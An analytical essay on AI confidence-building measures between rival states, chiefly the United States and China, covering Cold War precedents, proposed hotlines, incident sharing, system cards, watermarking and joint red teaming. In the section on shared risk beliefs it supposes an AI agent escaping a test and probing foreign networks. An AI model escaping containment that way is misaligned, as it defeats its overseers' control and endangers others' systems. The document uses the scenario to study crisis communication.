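# Confidence-building measures for AI between rival states: how they work and whether they require shared values

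## What confidence-building measures are and how they are applied to AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that a state takes to make its conduct or intentions clearer to a rival without limiting its own weapons. Examples include a direct line between two heads of government and advance notice of a large military exercise. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War to lower the chance of a war that neither wanted. In the 2020s, researchers, diplomats and AI companies have proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence.

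Most confidence-building measures (CBMs) work through transparency, notification or monitoring, according to Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A state can adopt a measure alone, with one rival or within a large group, and no treaty obliges it to continue. But Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found that governments have met abrupt withdrawals from long-standing practices with stern political reactions. States can therefore come to expect compliance with a voluntary measure.

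Arms control differs from CBMs in that states agree to give up developing, fielding or using certain weapons. The distinction is slightly blurred because some CBMs also restrict what states do. In the 1999 edition of the Vienna Document, a European agreement, states limited how often they would hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks, without having to give up any tanks. Puscas counts this limit as a "constraint" CBM.

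The difference matters in practice for AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that an absolute ban on military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. Diplomats negotiating under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also deal only with things they can identify as weapons. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is not a weapon, but it could affect the course of a crisis. States can agree on a CBM without settling such definitions first. Delegates whom UNIDIR consulted pointed out that governments developed CBMs for outer space without an agreed definition of a space weapon.

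Domestic AI regulation governs dealings between companies and the people who use their products, whereas a CBM governs what one state can learn about, or expect from, another. The same tool may serve both purposes. For example, a label on AI-generated video protects consumers at home and may also keep a foreign ministry from acting on a forgery.

### Origins in the Cold War

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union looked for better ways to communicate. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum to set up the hotline, which began as two telegraph circuits, one by wire and one by radio. Both governments accepted that they might go to war, but, as Horowitz and Scharre put it, they shared an interest in doing so only by deliberate decision. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies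 and set up regular consultations between officers.

The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and invite observers, all voluntarily. They added verification provisions in the Stockholm Document of 1986, and accepted on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information in the Vienna Document of 1990. States later applied such measures to biological research, cyberspace and outer space, but the measures did not always achieve their aims.

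### How a measure works

Suppose a state moves armoured units towards a border for an exercise. Its rival can see the tanks but does not know why they are there. Because wrongly assuming good will would be dangerous, the rival tends to assume hostile intent and puts its own forces on alert. The first state sees the alert, does not know that its own exercise caused it, and has to guess at its rival's intent in turn. Scholars call the underlying condition the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Public statements can have the same effect. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* advises governments to stop speaking of an "AI arms race" and not to advertise their systems as a decisive advantage, because a rival who hears this will conclude that it must arm quickly.

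A CBM interrupts that sequence at a particular point. If the first state gives notice before the units move, the rival already has an innocent explanation when the photographs arrive. Observers at the exercise can check that explanation. A hotline helps later, after the alarm has been raised but before anyone has responded. "Rules of the road" settle in advance which manoeuvres count as routine, so that departures from them stand out. Officers who meet every year at least know whom to call.

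Confidence-building measures (CBMs) address the risk that states will misread each other. They do not restrain a government that wants war, and a dishonest government could use a notice as cover for an attack. Their value therefore depends on how much of the danger between two states comes from misreading rather than real hostility. Disagreements about CBMs often begin with disagreement over this question.

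### What AI adds to the ambiguity

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop, distinguishes three ways in which AI could set states against each other, following an article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators intensify a situation by using an AI system inappropriately, though the term generally covers any crisis made worse by actions whose effect on the other side was unintended. Unintentional conflict can happen because states are unsure how their algorithms will behave and so cannot signal reliably to an adversary. They may then end up fighting although neither meant to, even without a malfunction or misuse.

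If an armed patrol drone fires on a foreign coastguard ship, the ship's crew cannot tell why from what they see. The drone's sensor may have failed, or an officer may have sent it out in the wrong mode. The drone may also have worked exactly as its builders intended, while the ship's government mistook the shot for a deliberate message.

Horowitz and Scharre give several reasons why the guess is harder with machines. A human crew can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even where the rules no longer fit. It may also be out of radio contact, so a leader who wants to stop cannot recall it. And a rival can count missiles from a satellite but cannot inspect software. The point about orders dates from 2021 and fits a drone with fixed rules better than today's language models, which can interpret loosely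 worded instructions. Both are still difficult for an outside observer to judge. Horowitz and Scharre concede that little of this is wholly new, citing the Battle of New Orleans, which was fought after the treaty to end the War of 1812 had been signed because the news travelled slowly.

The workshop's main illustration predates modern AI. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, Aegis first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and a commander whom critics described as needlessly aggressive was working under high pressure. The commander of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgement and did not pass his view on. Aegis later corrected its identification, but the operators kept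 to the first one. Both the system and the people around it were at fault, and an outsider would have found it very hard to tell how much each contributed.

They chose this case because, in 2023, harms from foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data that users can adapt to many tasks) were still "nascent or empirically unconfirmed". The case is good evidence that people in a crisis overtrust machines, but weaker evidence about foundation models, which have problems of their own. A model that summarises surveillance data can insert plausible falsehoods that a hurried analyst will miss. Forgery is another problem. In March 2022, a fabricated video circulated in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender.

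### Proposals from 2020 to 2024

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for drawing on Cold War confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI. They argued that states that have never fought with a new technology cannot know how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare, and that talking could help them learn faster. After examining the conditions that produced the first CBMs, however, they thought such measures were unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them, a caution that later authors have sometimes overlooked.

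The following year Horowitz and Scharre listed many possible measures, from talks between academics to a promise by nuclear powers that a human will make every launch decision. The best known is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 naval accord. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, tell one another about deployments in disputed areas, and keep a channel open for questions, possibly a hotline. Even though a rival cannot read a drone's code, it can watch what the drone does and compare that with the agreed rules.

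Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that it would be against a state's own interest to break. For example, a government might declare that its unmanned vessels will never fire first but will always fire back. If every government did so, none would gain by firing first. They also cite the long-standing law, before the First World War, on how warships could stop and seize merchant vessels. Submarines could not obey it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and it gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. An incidents agreement for AI would hold only as long as navies could comply without losing their advantage.

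UNIDIR extended the idea to more states and to non-military uses. Puscas (2022), in the framing paper *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, set out a two-phase plan to map the risks and then look for measures together with governments and others. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* completed the mapping in 2023. In May 2024 the institute gathered delegates from every UN regional group and asked them to score ten proposals, some with two variants, from 1 to 4 on political acceptability and on expected impact.

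A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, and 3.3 for impact. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. A new UN expert group on CBMs for AI scored lowest on both, at 2.5 and 2.7. The gaps are small, and Puscas warns that a larger group of states might have answered differently. Still, the most acceptable measure was one that a state can take alone and that requires little of it. She concluded that governments want to pursue CBMs and differ mainly over how far they will commit. A year later, in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) still described global talks on military AI as deadlocked and turned to CBMs as a set of tools.

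### The 2023 workshop and its measures

Most of these proposals concern armed forces, but the 2023 workshop dealt with foundation models, which companies build. OpenAI's geopolitics team hosted it with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, and people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society took part. The named authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Berkeley, and research centres such as the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None listed a Chinese or Russian affiliation, though some participants stayed anonymous. Their proposals are best read as a list of things one side thought it could offer. They left out cyber risks because they thought the subject deserved its own forum.

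The first measure on the list is the hotline, which lets a government tell a rival whether a person or a machine caused an alarming event, and state its red lines before anyone crosses them. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is an example. A hotline is useful only if someone answers it, and Shoker and colleagues thought this might depend on shared values about the risks.

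Incident sharing extends the exchange to failures that have caused no crisis, including near misses. Airlines and hospitals already do this to prevent repetition. Between rivals, it would also provide precedents, so a government that knows a type of model has misbehaved in a certain way before would be slower to interpret the next case as an attack. Participants suggested a database for security incidents, which might focus on unusual vulnerabilities and behaviours that emerge unexpectedly. They could not settle what counts as an incident, since the term could cover events as different as the discovery that a model can design a toxic agent and a large disinformation campaign run with an ordinary model. They also did not know why a state would report honestly, or how it could do so while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

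Developers use system cards to describe what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found when they attacked it. A rival can learn about the model's capabilities and weak points without getting access to it or enough detail to copy it. For military systems, the workshop wanted cards to cover overreliance by human operators too, so that outsiders could better understand an accident. The weakness of system cards is that they are hard to verify. They often describe the base model, but the public can use only a version that the company has since trained to be safer, so third parties cannot easily reproduce the results. Adversaries also have reasons to exaggerate or understate their models' abilities.

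Provenance methods and watermarks have the narrower purpose of showing where a piece of content came from. A cryptographically protected provenance record can list the model that made an image and the later edits. A text watermark is a pattern of improbable word choices that a detector can recognise. If a government consistently marks its own material, a rival has some reason to doubt an unmarked speech attributed to that government's president. But paraphrasing can strip a watermark from text, JPEG compression can remove some image watermarks, and forgers can add marks to authentic content. Some states also value ambiguity because it lets them act without taking the blame. The workshop suggested that a state could commit, even unilaterally, to using these tools in its diplomatic and security work.

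Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or show dangerous abilities. When rivals test a model together, each can see what it does instead of having to trust a system card. Shoker and colleagues drew on two precedents, a public test of several companies' systems at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 and Locked Shields, a NATO cyber exercise that drew over 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Both involved companies or states on broadly good terms.

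Tabletop exercises do not require access to any model. Participants act out their responses to an invented crisis, and each side learns how the other's emergency procedures work and what the other might mistake for aggression. Rivals can hold these exercises as Track 2 dialogue, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. But according to the workshop, even a simulation can be difficult to organise where trust is low.

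The last item is sharing datasets and evaluations, chiefly those that developers use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests and to check that they do. A rival would learn which requests a developer considers dangerous and how reliably its models refuse them. Export law limits this sharing, because American rules restrict what companies may tell foreigners about technologies on the US munitions list. Many laboratories avoid the problem by testing only with uncontrolled information. Refusals also cover only dangers already identified.

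Almost every item on the list depends on private companies. During the Cold War, the government that announced a military exercise also commanded the troops. Today a foreign ministry can promise watermarks, but the developer has to build them in, and the developer also writes the system card and holds the test results. Participants worried that diplomats may not know what the models inside their own borders can do, which makes it hard to reassure anyone else about them. Companies also have their own reasons for reluctance, such as trade secrets and customers who dislike visible watermarks. But they can publish safety research while keeping their work on capabilities private, and several already do. Making a model able to explain nuclear physics, for example, is a separate line of research from making it refuse to help build a bomb. Horowitz and Scharre are less sure that safety can be separated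 from strength in military use, because a rival that learns to test its systems properly will field more effective ones.

### Three meanings of "shared values"

Whether rivals will use any of these measures depends on what they already have in common, but writers differ on what that must be. The workshop's remark about hotlines refers to values, while Horowitz and Scharre write that CBMs need shared interests. "Shared values" can itself mean at least three largely unrelated conditions.

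States share political values when they agree on how societies should be governed and what the world order should be. The United States and the Soviet Union shared almost none when they set up their hotline. States share risk beliefs when they agree on which AI failures or misuses are likely and how bad they would be. Governments with opposed political systems might both expect a faulty model to mislead an early-warning officer, while friendly governments might disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A state trusts a measure when it believes that taking part will not weaken its own security. A government could agree with a rival about every AI risk and still refuse to publish a system card because it expects the rival to search the card for weaknesses.

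Rival states may need to share one or more of these before a confidence-building measure for AI can work, or a common interest in avoiding conflict may be enough on its own.

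## The view that shared risk beliefs must come first

The case for shared beliefs comes from the 2023 workshop's discussion of hotlines. Shoker and colleagues wrote that the successful use of a hotline "may require" common values about the risks of foundation models and a mutual belief that CBMs make unnecessary military escalation less likely. They used "values" to mean beliefs about risk, not political values. They hedged the claim and made it only about hotlines, one of several measures on their list. But the reasoning behind it is stronger than the hedge suggests. If it holds more widely, governments that set up AI channels before they agree on AI risks are acting in the wrong order.

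### Why the beliefs would have to come before the call

An official will answer a hotline only if he believes that the event is dangerous enough to justify talking to a rival and that talking will not harm his own side. The caller cannot persuade him of either during the crisis, because an official who lacks these beliefs will refuse to talk. He must therefore hold both before the call comes, and a hotline installed without them will go unanswered.

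Rivals will probably often lack shared beliefs about risk. Shoker and colleagues noted that states routinely disagree about how severe a threat is, and that they pursue technologies that protect their own borders even at the expense of global security.

Rival states probably find it harder to agree that a danger is serious when it comes from AI. When a radar shows incoming missiles, nobody needs persuading that it matters. Suppose instead that an American official calls to say that an AI agent has escaped from a test and is probing foreign networks. A counterpart who shares the caller's worry about such agents will start checking his own systems, but one who thinks the worry is exaggerated may take the warning as a cover story for an ordinary intrusion.

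The Cold War seems to support the argument, and at least one Chinese military author, Ge Jun, has read it that way. Ge is an officer and researcher in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). His paper, *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, lists four changes that made the American and Soviet measures possible. One is that leaders on both sides realised after the Cuban Missile Crisis that a full-scale war could bring disaster on all of humanity. Ge calls this consensus the basis for dialogue. Two other changes, in the balance of power and in the international system, mostly came after the two governments set up their hotline in 1963. The last, a change in leaders' thinking, consists largely of Khrushchev and Kennedy drawing the same conclusion about nuclear war. Shared fear therefore explains the first hotline better than anything else on Ge's list.

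A government that signs up to a channel may not mean to use it. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Chinese leaders have usually suspended contact with the United States during a crisis and then negotiated new channels once it was over. Freeman and McFarland think that Beijing values these negotiations as a way of repairing relations and remains sceptical about rapid communication during the crisis itself. If they are right, signing up to a channel is weak evidence that a government holds the beliefs the argument requires.

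### The refused call of February 2023

The workshop's own example is the balloon incident of 2023, the year it met. On 4 February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had spent several days crossing the United States. Immediately afterwards, according to a Pentagon statement in the South China Morning Post, the Department of Defense requested a secure call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined. Its government maintained that the craft was a weather balloon thrown off course, and CNN (2023) noted its rare expression of "regret". The defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, later gave the official reason for refusing the call, which The Washington Times (2023) quoted from the state news agency. He said that by using force, the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue between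 the two militaries.

The two governments describe a request for a call that was refused, whereas Shoker and colleagues wrote of a refusal "to answer a hotline call". The Defense Telephone Link was not built for instant conversation. *Risky Competition* (2022), by Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent armed conflict, explains that a side must ask to use the link at least 48 hours ahead, and the other side has 24 hours to reply. An American request goes first to an office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and not to the person the caller wants to reach.

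The timing also matters because Austin asked to talk after the balloon had come down, when the two governments had much to argue about but no obvious collision to prevent. Chen (2023), writing later that month, concluded that the channel needs a foundation of trust and that governments should keep it for true emergencies. Chinese experts had already told Crisis Group that Beijing would answer the phone in a "real crisis", and the balloon may not have counted as one.

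Other explanations appeared within weeks, and the workshop drew on those collected in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. Michael Green, who had advised two American presidents on Asia, said that the PLA sees transparency as a disadvantage and does not want to make American patrols over the South China Sea any easier. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," he said. Unnamed Chinese sources close to the government reportedly said that Washington uses hotlines to normalise increasingly brazen behaviour. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said instead that nobody in the Chinese chain of command wants to take the blame for a mistake or carry bad news to the top. Unlike Green, he doubted that the Chinese were being unpredictable to deter anyone.

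Shoker and colleagues took these explanations as signs that the two militaries interpreted the threat landscape differently, but that description fits some of them poorly. On Green's account, Chinese and American officers could agree exactly on the odds of a mid-air collision. The tactic even depends on near agreement, because American crews will not be nervous about a danger they do not believe in. The two sides differ in their interests, since the United States wants to reduce the risk and China finds it useful.

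The complaint about normalising brazen behaviour is closer to the workshop's claim because it concerns the measure itself. Chinese officials who think a working hotline would encourage American operations, and so leave China less secure, do not trust the hotline, whatever they think about the danger of accidents.

Cha's explanation is about organisation. Crisis Group reported that senior Chinese officials, unlike their American counterparts, cannot decide on their own to talk, and have little to say until the leadership has settled its position. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who dealt directly with a foreign government could face charges of foreign influence. Agreement about AI risks would not remove these constraints, though one could trace them to political values, since a one-party state has reasons to centralise such decisions. Tan's official reason is instead that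 the refusal is a protest.

The best evidence that beliefs about danger matter comes from comparing the balloon incident with the autumn of 2020, when many people in Beijing feared that the United States was about to attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands. American defence officials used the same telephone link to say that no attack was coming, and one of them told Crisis Group that their Chinese counterparts had called the information extremely important. Freeman and McFarland infer that the Chinese side welcomes calls when it thinks military action may be imminent. The political systems and the chain of command were much the same in both years, so neither can explain the difference by itself.

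But the 2020 case does not show a shared belief about the risk. Each side had its own reason to talk: Chinese officials feared an attack that the Americans knew they were not planning, and the Americans worried about what that fear might lead to.

### Political trust and the seat-belt argument

Chinese officials often ask for something broader than agreement about risks. When American officials sought a hotline in 2021, Tan replied that Washington should not claim to want one while building up its forces in the Asia-Pacific. *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) sets this answer beside Beijing's repeated calls to "rebuild mutual trust". That December, in a statement quoted by Crisis Group, the defence ministry went further, calling the safety of ships and aircraft "indivisible from national security" and naming American military activity as the root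 cause of the danger.

If American patrols near China are the source of the risk, rules for safer encounters address a symptom and require China to show restraint towards ships it thinks should not be there. A Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Chinese experts also complained that the benefits are lopsided, since the PLA seldom operates near the United States. On this view, the political quarrel must ease before military transparency makes sense.

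Freeman and McFarland use the phrase "seatbelts for speeders" to summarize how Chinese leaders see hotlines and similar mechanisms. The worry is that, just as a driver who feels protected may drive faster, an American commander who knows that a call can contain an accident may send more ships. According to Haenle, some Chinese scholars therefore see talks about operational safety as an unwelcome endorsement of the operations. Others think that contact that reduces uncertainty works against the PLA's aim of deterring the United States.

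To illustrate the point about speeding, suppose a hotline halves the chance that an encounter becomes a crisis. If the United States then doubles its patrols, the expected number of crises stays the same. Freeman and McFarland do not measure whether anything like this happens. American patrols certainly have other causes. Crisis Group interpreted the record thirteen American naval transits of the Taiwan Strait in 2020 as a sign of concern about a possible Chinese invasion.

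American writers make the same argument about China. In *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, Stokes and Cooper (2020) start from Thomas Schelling's idea that a state can deter a rival with a threat that "leaves something to chance", because neither side fully controls where a confrontation will end. Reducing that element of chance may make a government more willing to start a confrontation. Stokes and Cooper therefore advise Washington to seek new mechanisms with China only where these would restrain risky Chinese behaviour rather than embolden it. Writers on each side are cautious about CBMs because they fear emboldening the other.

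Chinese authors disagree about whether trust or mechanisms should come first. Ge thinks China should pursue CBMs with the United States, but recommends first building strategic trust through other kinds of cooperation. Zhang Tuosheng, of Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, would start with crisis management rather than wait for relations to improve. Zhang (2021), in *加强危机管理是当前中美、中日安全关系的首要任务* ("Strengthening crisis management is the top priority in current China-US and China-Japan security relations"), argues that good crisis management would help the wider relationship settle into a period of mutual adjustment. If it fails, he expects friction to lead to a military crisis and then to full confrontation.

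It is hard to know how far Zhang's views reflect those of anyone in power. In Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, a set of commentaries on translated Chinese articles, Joel Wuthnow doubts that top PLA officers share the outlook of civilian scholars. He also notes that Chinese negotiators tend to want agreement on principles while Americans value concrete steps, so the Chinese bureaucracy may pay little attention to a hotline proposal unless there is already a political consensus.

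That consensus could be very demanding. According to Freeman and McFarland, Beijing traces the instability to Washington's failure to accept the legitimacy of China's political system and respect its "core interests". Doing so would not require shared political values, since a government can recognise a system that it would never adopt. But it would require much more than the workshop did. Engineers from both countries might agree on how a model fails without bringing their governments any closer on Taiwan.

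The reluctance may also partly reflect relative strength. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who contends that China finds it harder to act as openly because it lacks the military parity with the United States that the Soviet Union had. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassurance. A government that believed it was behind in AI could reason the same way.

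### Whether willingness to answer has to rest on shared beliefs

The argument is right that a hotline depends on someone's willingness to respond, but it is less convincing about where that willingness comes from. In 2020 it was enough that one side was afraid and the other was worried about that fear. The argument may also be circular. If the only evidence that two governments lack a common view of the risk is that one refused a call, the refusal cannot also show that a common view was necessary. Showing that would take separate evidence of what the officials believed, and for February 2023 the public record consists mostly of a spokesman's statement and outsiders' guesses.

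Believing that a call would reduce tension may not be enough to make an official take it, either. Hsiao and colleagues quote a 2018 article in which Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University wrote that escalation is "often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". They also cite a 2011 piece in which Zhang described the aim as "fighting without breaking". Both men considered the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis a success because they believed a show of force had discouraged further moves towards Taiwanese independence. An official who thinks like this may accept that a call would reduce tension and decline it for that reason, at least until he has made his point. USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* also attributes part of the problem to different ideas of what crisis communication is for.

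A better-designed channel could work even when states are less willing to use it. Freeman and McFarland discuss a proposal by Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, for a text-based line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese officer could then confirm receipt while the leadership decided how to respond. The officer would not have to share the sender's view of the danger and would run less risk of blame. Such a line would do little if the leadership wanted to keep the other side nervous, but it might avoid some of the organisational problems that Cha described.

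Shared risk beliefs also cannot be a precondition for every measure. Shoker and colleagues expected joint exercises and incident sharing to supply data from which rivals could form a common view of the risks, so those measures would have to work before that view existed. And a state can publish a system card without a rival's cooperation.

For hotlines, then, the workshop's two beliefs are not equally important. The first may only require each side to sense that silence could be harmful, which may be achievable for AI. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety"), sees the two countries beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, and argues that dialogue can manage common risks without ending their rivalry. The second belief, that answering is harmless, looks harder to establish. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks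 into a Chinese network, and American officials call to explain that it was an accident. Chinese officials might believe the explanation but still worry that accepting it would make the next such accident easier to excuse.

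## The view that rivals need only overlapping interests

Some Cold War strategists argued that enemies can work together to avoid a war neither wants while disagreeing about nearly everything else. In their view, states need confidence-building measures because their values and aims differ, and governments that already trusted each other would have little use for them. These strategists would have expected what happened in the war scare of 2020, when American and Chinese officials used their telephone link, each side for its own reason.

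### The Cold War argument

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) disputed the assumption that any gain for the Soviet Union was a loss for the United States. Both could lose, so both could gain by cooperating. His main example was the advantage of striking first. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, a government that prefers peace may still attack if it thinks war is coming, because waiting would be worse. Its rival has the same reason to hurry. Both are safer if neither can gain much by striking first. He thought the two countries also shared an interest in preventing false alarms, keeping third parties from dragging them into war, and saving money on weapons that would only cancel each other out.

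This common interest, he wrote, "does not depend on trust and good faith." He thought that pretending to trust each other could keep the two sides from seeing clearly what they had in common. He suggested that ancient despots may have managed this better. They exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass, and swapped spies so that each would receive authentic information, even though they hated and distrusted one another.

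Schelling and Morton Halperin based their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* on the same idea. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) quotes their premise that the military relationship with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", and gives their aims as avoiding an unwanted war, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war came. They used the term "arms control" more broadly than most later writers. Schelling's essay applied it to arrangements that left existing weapons in place, many of which would now count as CBMs.

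Looking back thirty years later in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that the "fundamental postulate" of arms control was that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common. He noted that even hardened cold warriors had accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. The surprising claim was that they had major reasons to cooperate on military policy, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest. He also pointed out that arms controllers never worried about British forces being vulnerable to an American or French attack. Weapons created a need for reassurance only between states that also had a political quarrel.

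### When rivals cooperate

A common interest does not guarantee cooperation. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used simple games to explain why. In each game, two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect, which gives four possible outcomes. The games differ in how a state ranks those outcomes.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate | It defects alone | Both defect | Its rival defects alone |
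| Prisoner's Dilemma | It defects alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | Its rival defects alone |
| Chicken | It defects alone | Both cooperate | Its rival defects alone | Both defect |

For example, Horowitz and Scharre worry in their CNAS paper that militaries will cut short their testing of AI systems because they fear that others will field untested systems first. If each side's first choice is for both to test properly, they are in a Stag Hunt, and credible information about the other's testing may be enough to keep both from rushing. If each would rather field its systems early while the other waits, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, defecting is the only rational choice, but when the game repeats indefinitely, each side has a reason to cooperate as long as the other does.

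Jervis concluded that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual cooperation, lose more from mutual defection, gain less by exploiting each other, lose less by being exploited, and expect each other to cooperate. Breaking a large bargain into small steps also helps, because each side can check what the other has done before risking more. Governments can do this with a hotline or an exchange of incident reports by starting with messages that reveal very little.

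Nothing on Jervis's list requires the two sides to agree on how to run a society. Political values still matter, because they affect how much a state loses if the other side exploits it. At worst it loses its sovereignty, a loss Jervis thought less serious between states with compatible ideologies or a common culture. Extreme differences in values therefore make cooperation harder, but a large enough gain can still outweigh the risk.

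### The argument applied to AI

Horowitz and Scharre based their proposals on the interest they thought every country has in preventing inadvertent war. In the same year, Horowitz and Kahn urged the Biden administration to seek international cooperation on military AI to prevent such wars while still pursuing American military leadership, and saw no contradiction between the two. Shoker and colleagues cite Horowitz and Kahn for the point that CBMs can start small and grow into formal rules, which is useful when trust is low.

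More recent American writers have applied this reasoning to China. CNAS (2026) expects the United States and China to remain "fierce rivals" and does not expect talks to resolve their disagreements. It considers military AI the easiest subject to make progress on because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 agreement that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

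*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) is the fullest application of this view to the arrangements of September 2026. Before Xi's visit to the White House that month, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two governments would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. According to the American account of the summit, the governments agreed on an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. According to the Chinese account, the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse, and AI must remain under human control.

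Lonergan argues that these arrangements are CBMs, not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification. The lack of verification would be a serious flaw in an arms control agreement, because a state that complied could fall behind one that cheated. A state that only agrees to send and receive warnings gives up much less, so these arrangements should be judged by whether the warnings make an unwanted crisis less likely.

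Lonergan describes the rivalry as fierce. She quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions, and China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that China also considers how AI might affect the security of its regime and ruling party. That concern might give Beijing a reason to want early warning of AI incidents, even though Washington has no reason to share it.

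Supporters within one country can have different motives too. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any enforceable limit on American AI firms and warns that talks could drift towards one. It still supports discussing shared concerns and setting up crisis channels, because neither would constrain American development. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the clearest opportunity for early cooperation is preventing misuse by non-state actors, starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse. This resembles Schelling's concern about third parties, since a criminal group's AI attack could be mistaken for a government's.

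A measure can last only if both sides get something out of it, whatever their motives. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier military talks between the two countries that such dialogues can continue when they are regular and narrow in scope and each side sees practical or strategic value in them.

### A rule for deciding whether to join

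A simple rule makes the argument easier to examine. It comes from none of these writers, and the numbers below are invented. A state joins a measure if

r × s × L > c

Here r is the state's own estimate of the yearly chance that AI will cause a crisis the state does not want, s is the share of that chance that the measure would remove, and L is what the state would lose in such a crisis. The left side is therefore the loss the state expects the measure to prevent each year. On the right, c is what the state expects to lose each year by revealing information or accepting constraints.

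Suppose two states consider an incident channel. Both think that it would remove half the risk (s = 0.5), that a crisis would do them 1,000 units of harm, and that joining would do them 4. They disagree only about how likely a crisis is. Party A puts the chance at 2% a year, so it expects to gain 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, and joins. Party B puts it at 0.4%, expects to gain only 2, and refuses. B would join if it thought the chance was above 4 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.8%.

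B could also keep its own estimate of 0.4%, rather than accept A's 2%, and join because it thinks a crisis would be more damaging. If B put the loss at 2,500, it would expect to gain 5, which is more than the cost of 4. The two governments may have different crises in mind. A might fear a faulty early-warning system, while B fears that a criminal group's AI agent will attack a power grid and that A will get the blame. They can disagree about r, L and why they are joining, provided that each passes its own threshold.

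Agreement about the risk is not enough either. If A and B both put the chance at 0.5%, each would expect to gain only 2.5 from the channel, and both would refuse it. This is the main difference between the overlapping-interest view and the view that shared risk beliefs must come first. On the overlapping-interest view, each side must worry enough about the risk to accept the measure's drawbacks, and how closely their worries match is secondary.

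A could get B to join in several ways. Evidence from a joint test might raise B's estimate of the risk. Redesigning the channel to require less technical detail might lower B's exposure cost from 4 to below 2. A could also compensate B. A would gain 6 after its own costs and B would lose 2, so if both measured these amounts in the same currency, A could pay B 3 and both would benefit. Jervis similarly advises a state to increase its rival's gains from cooperation, even when only the rival benefits from the increase.

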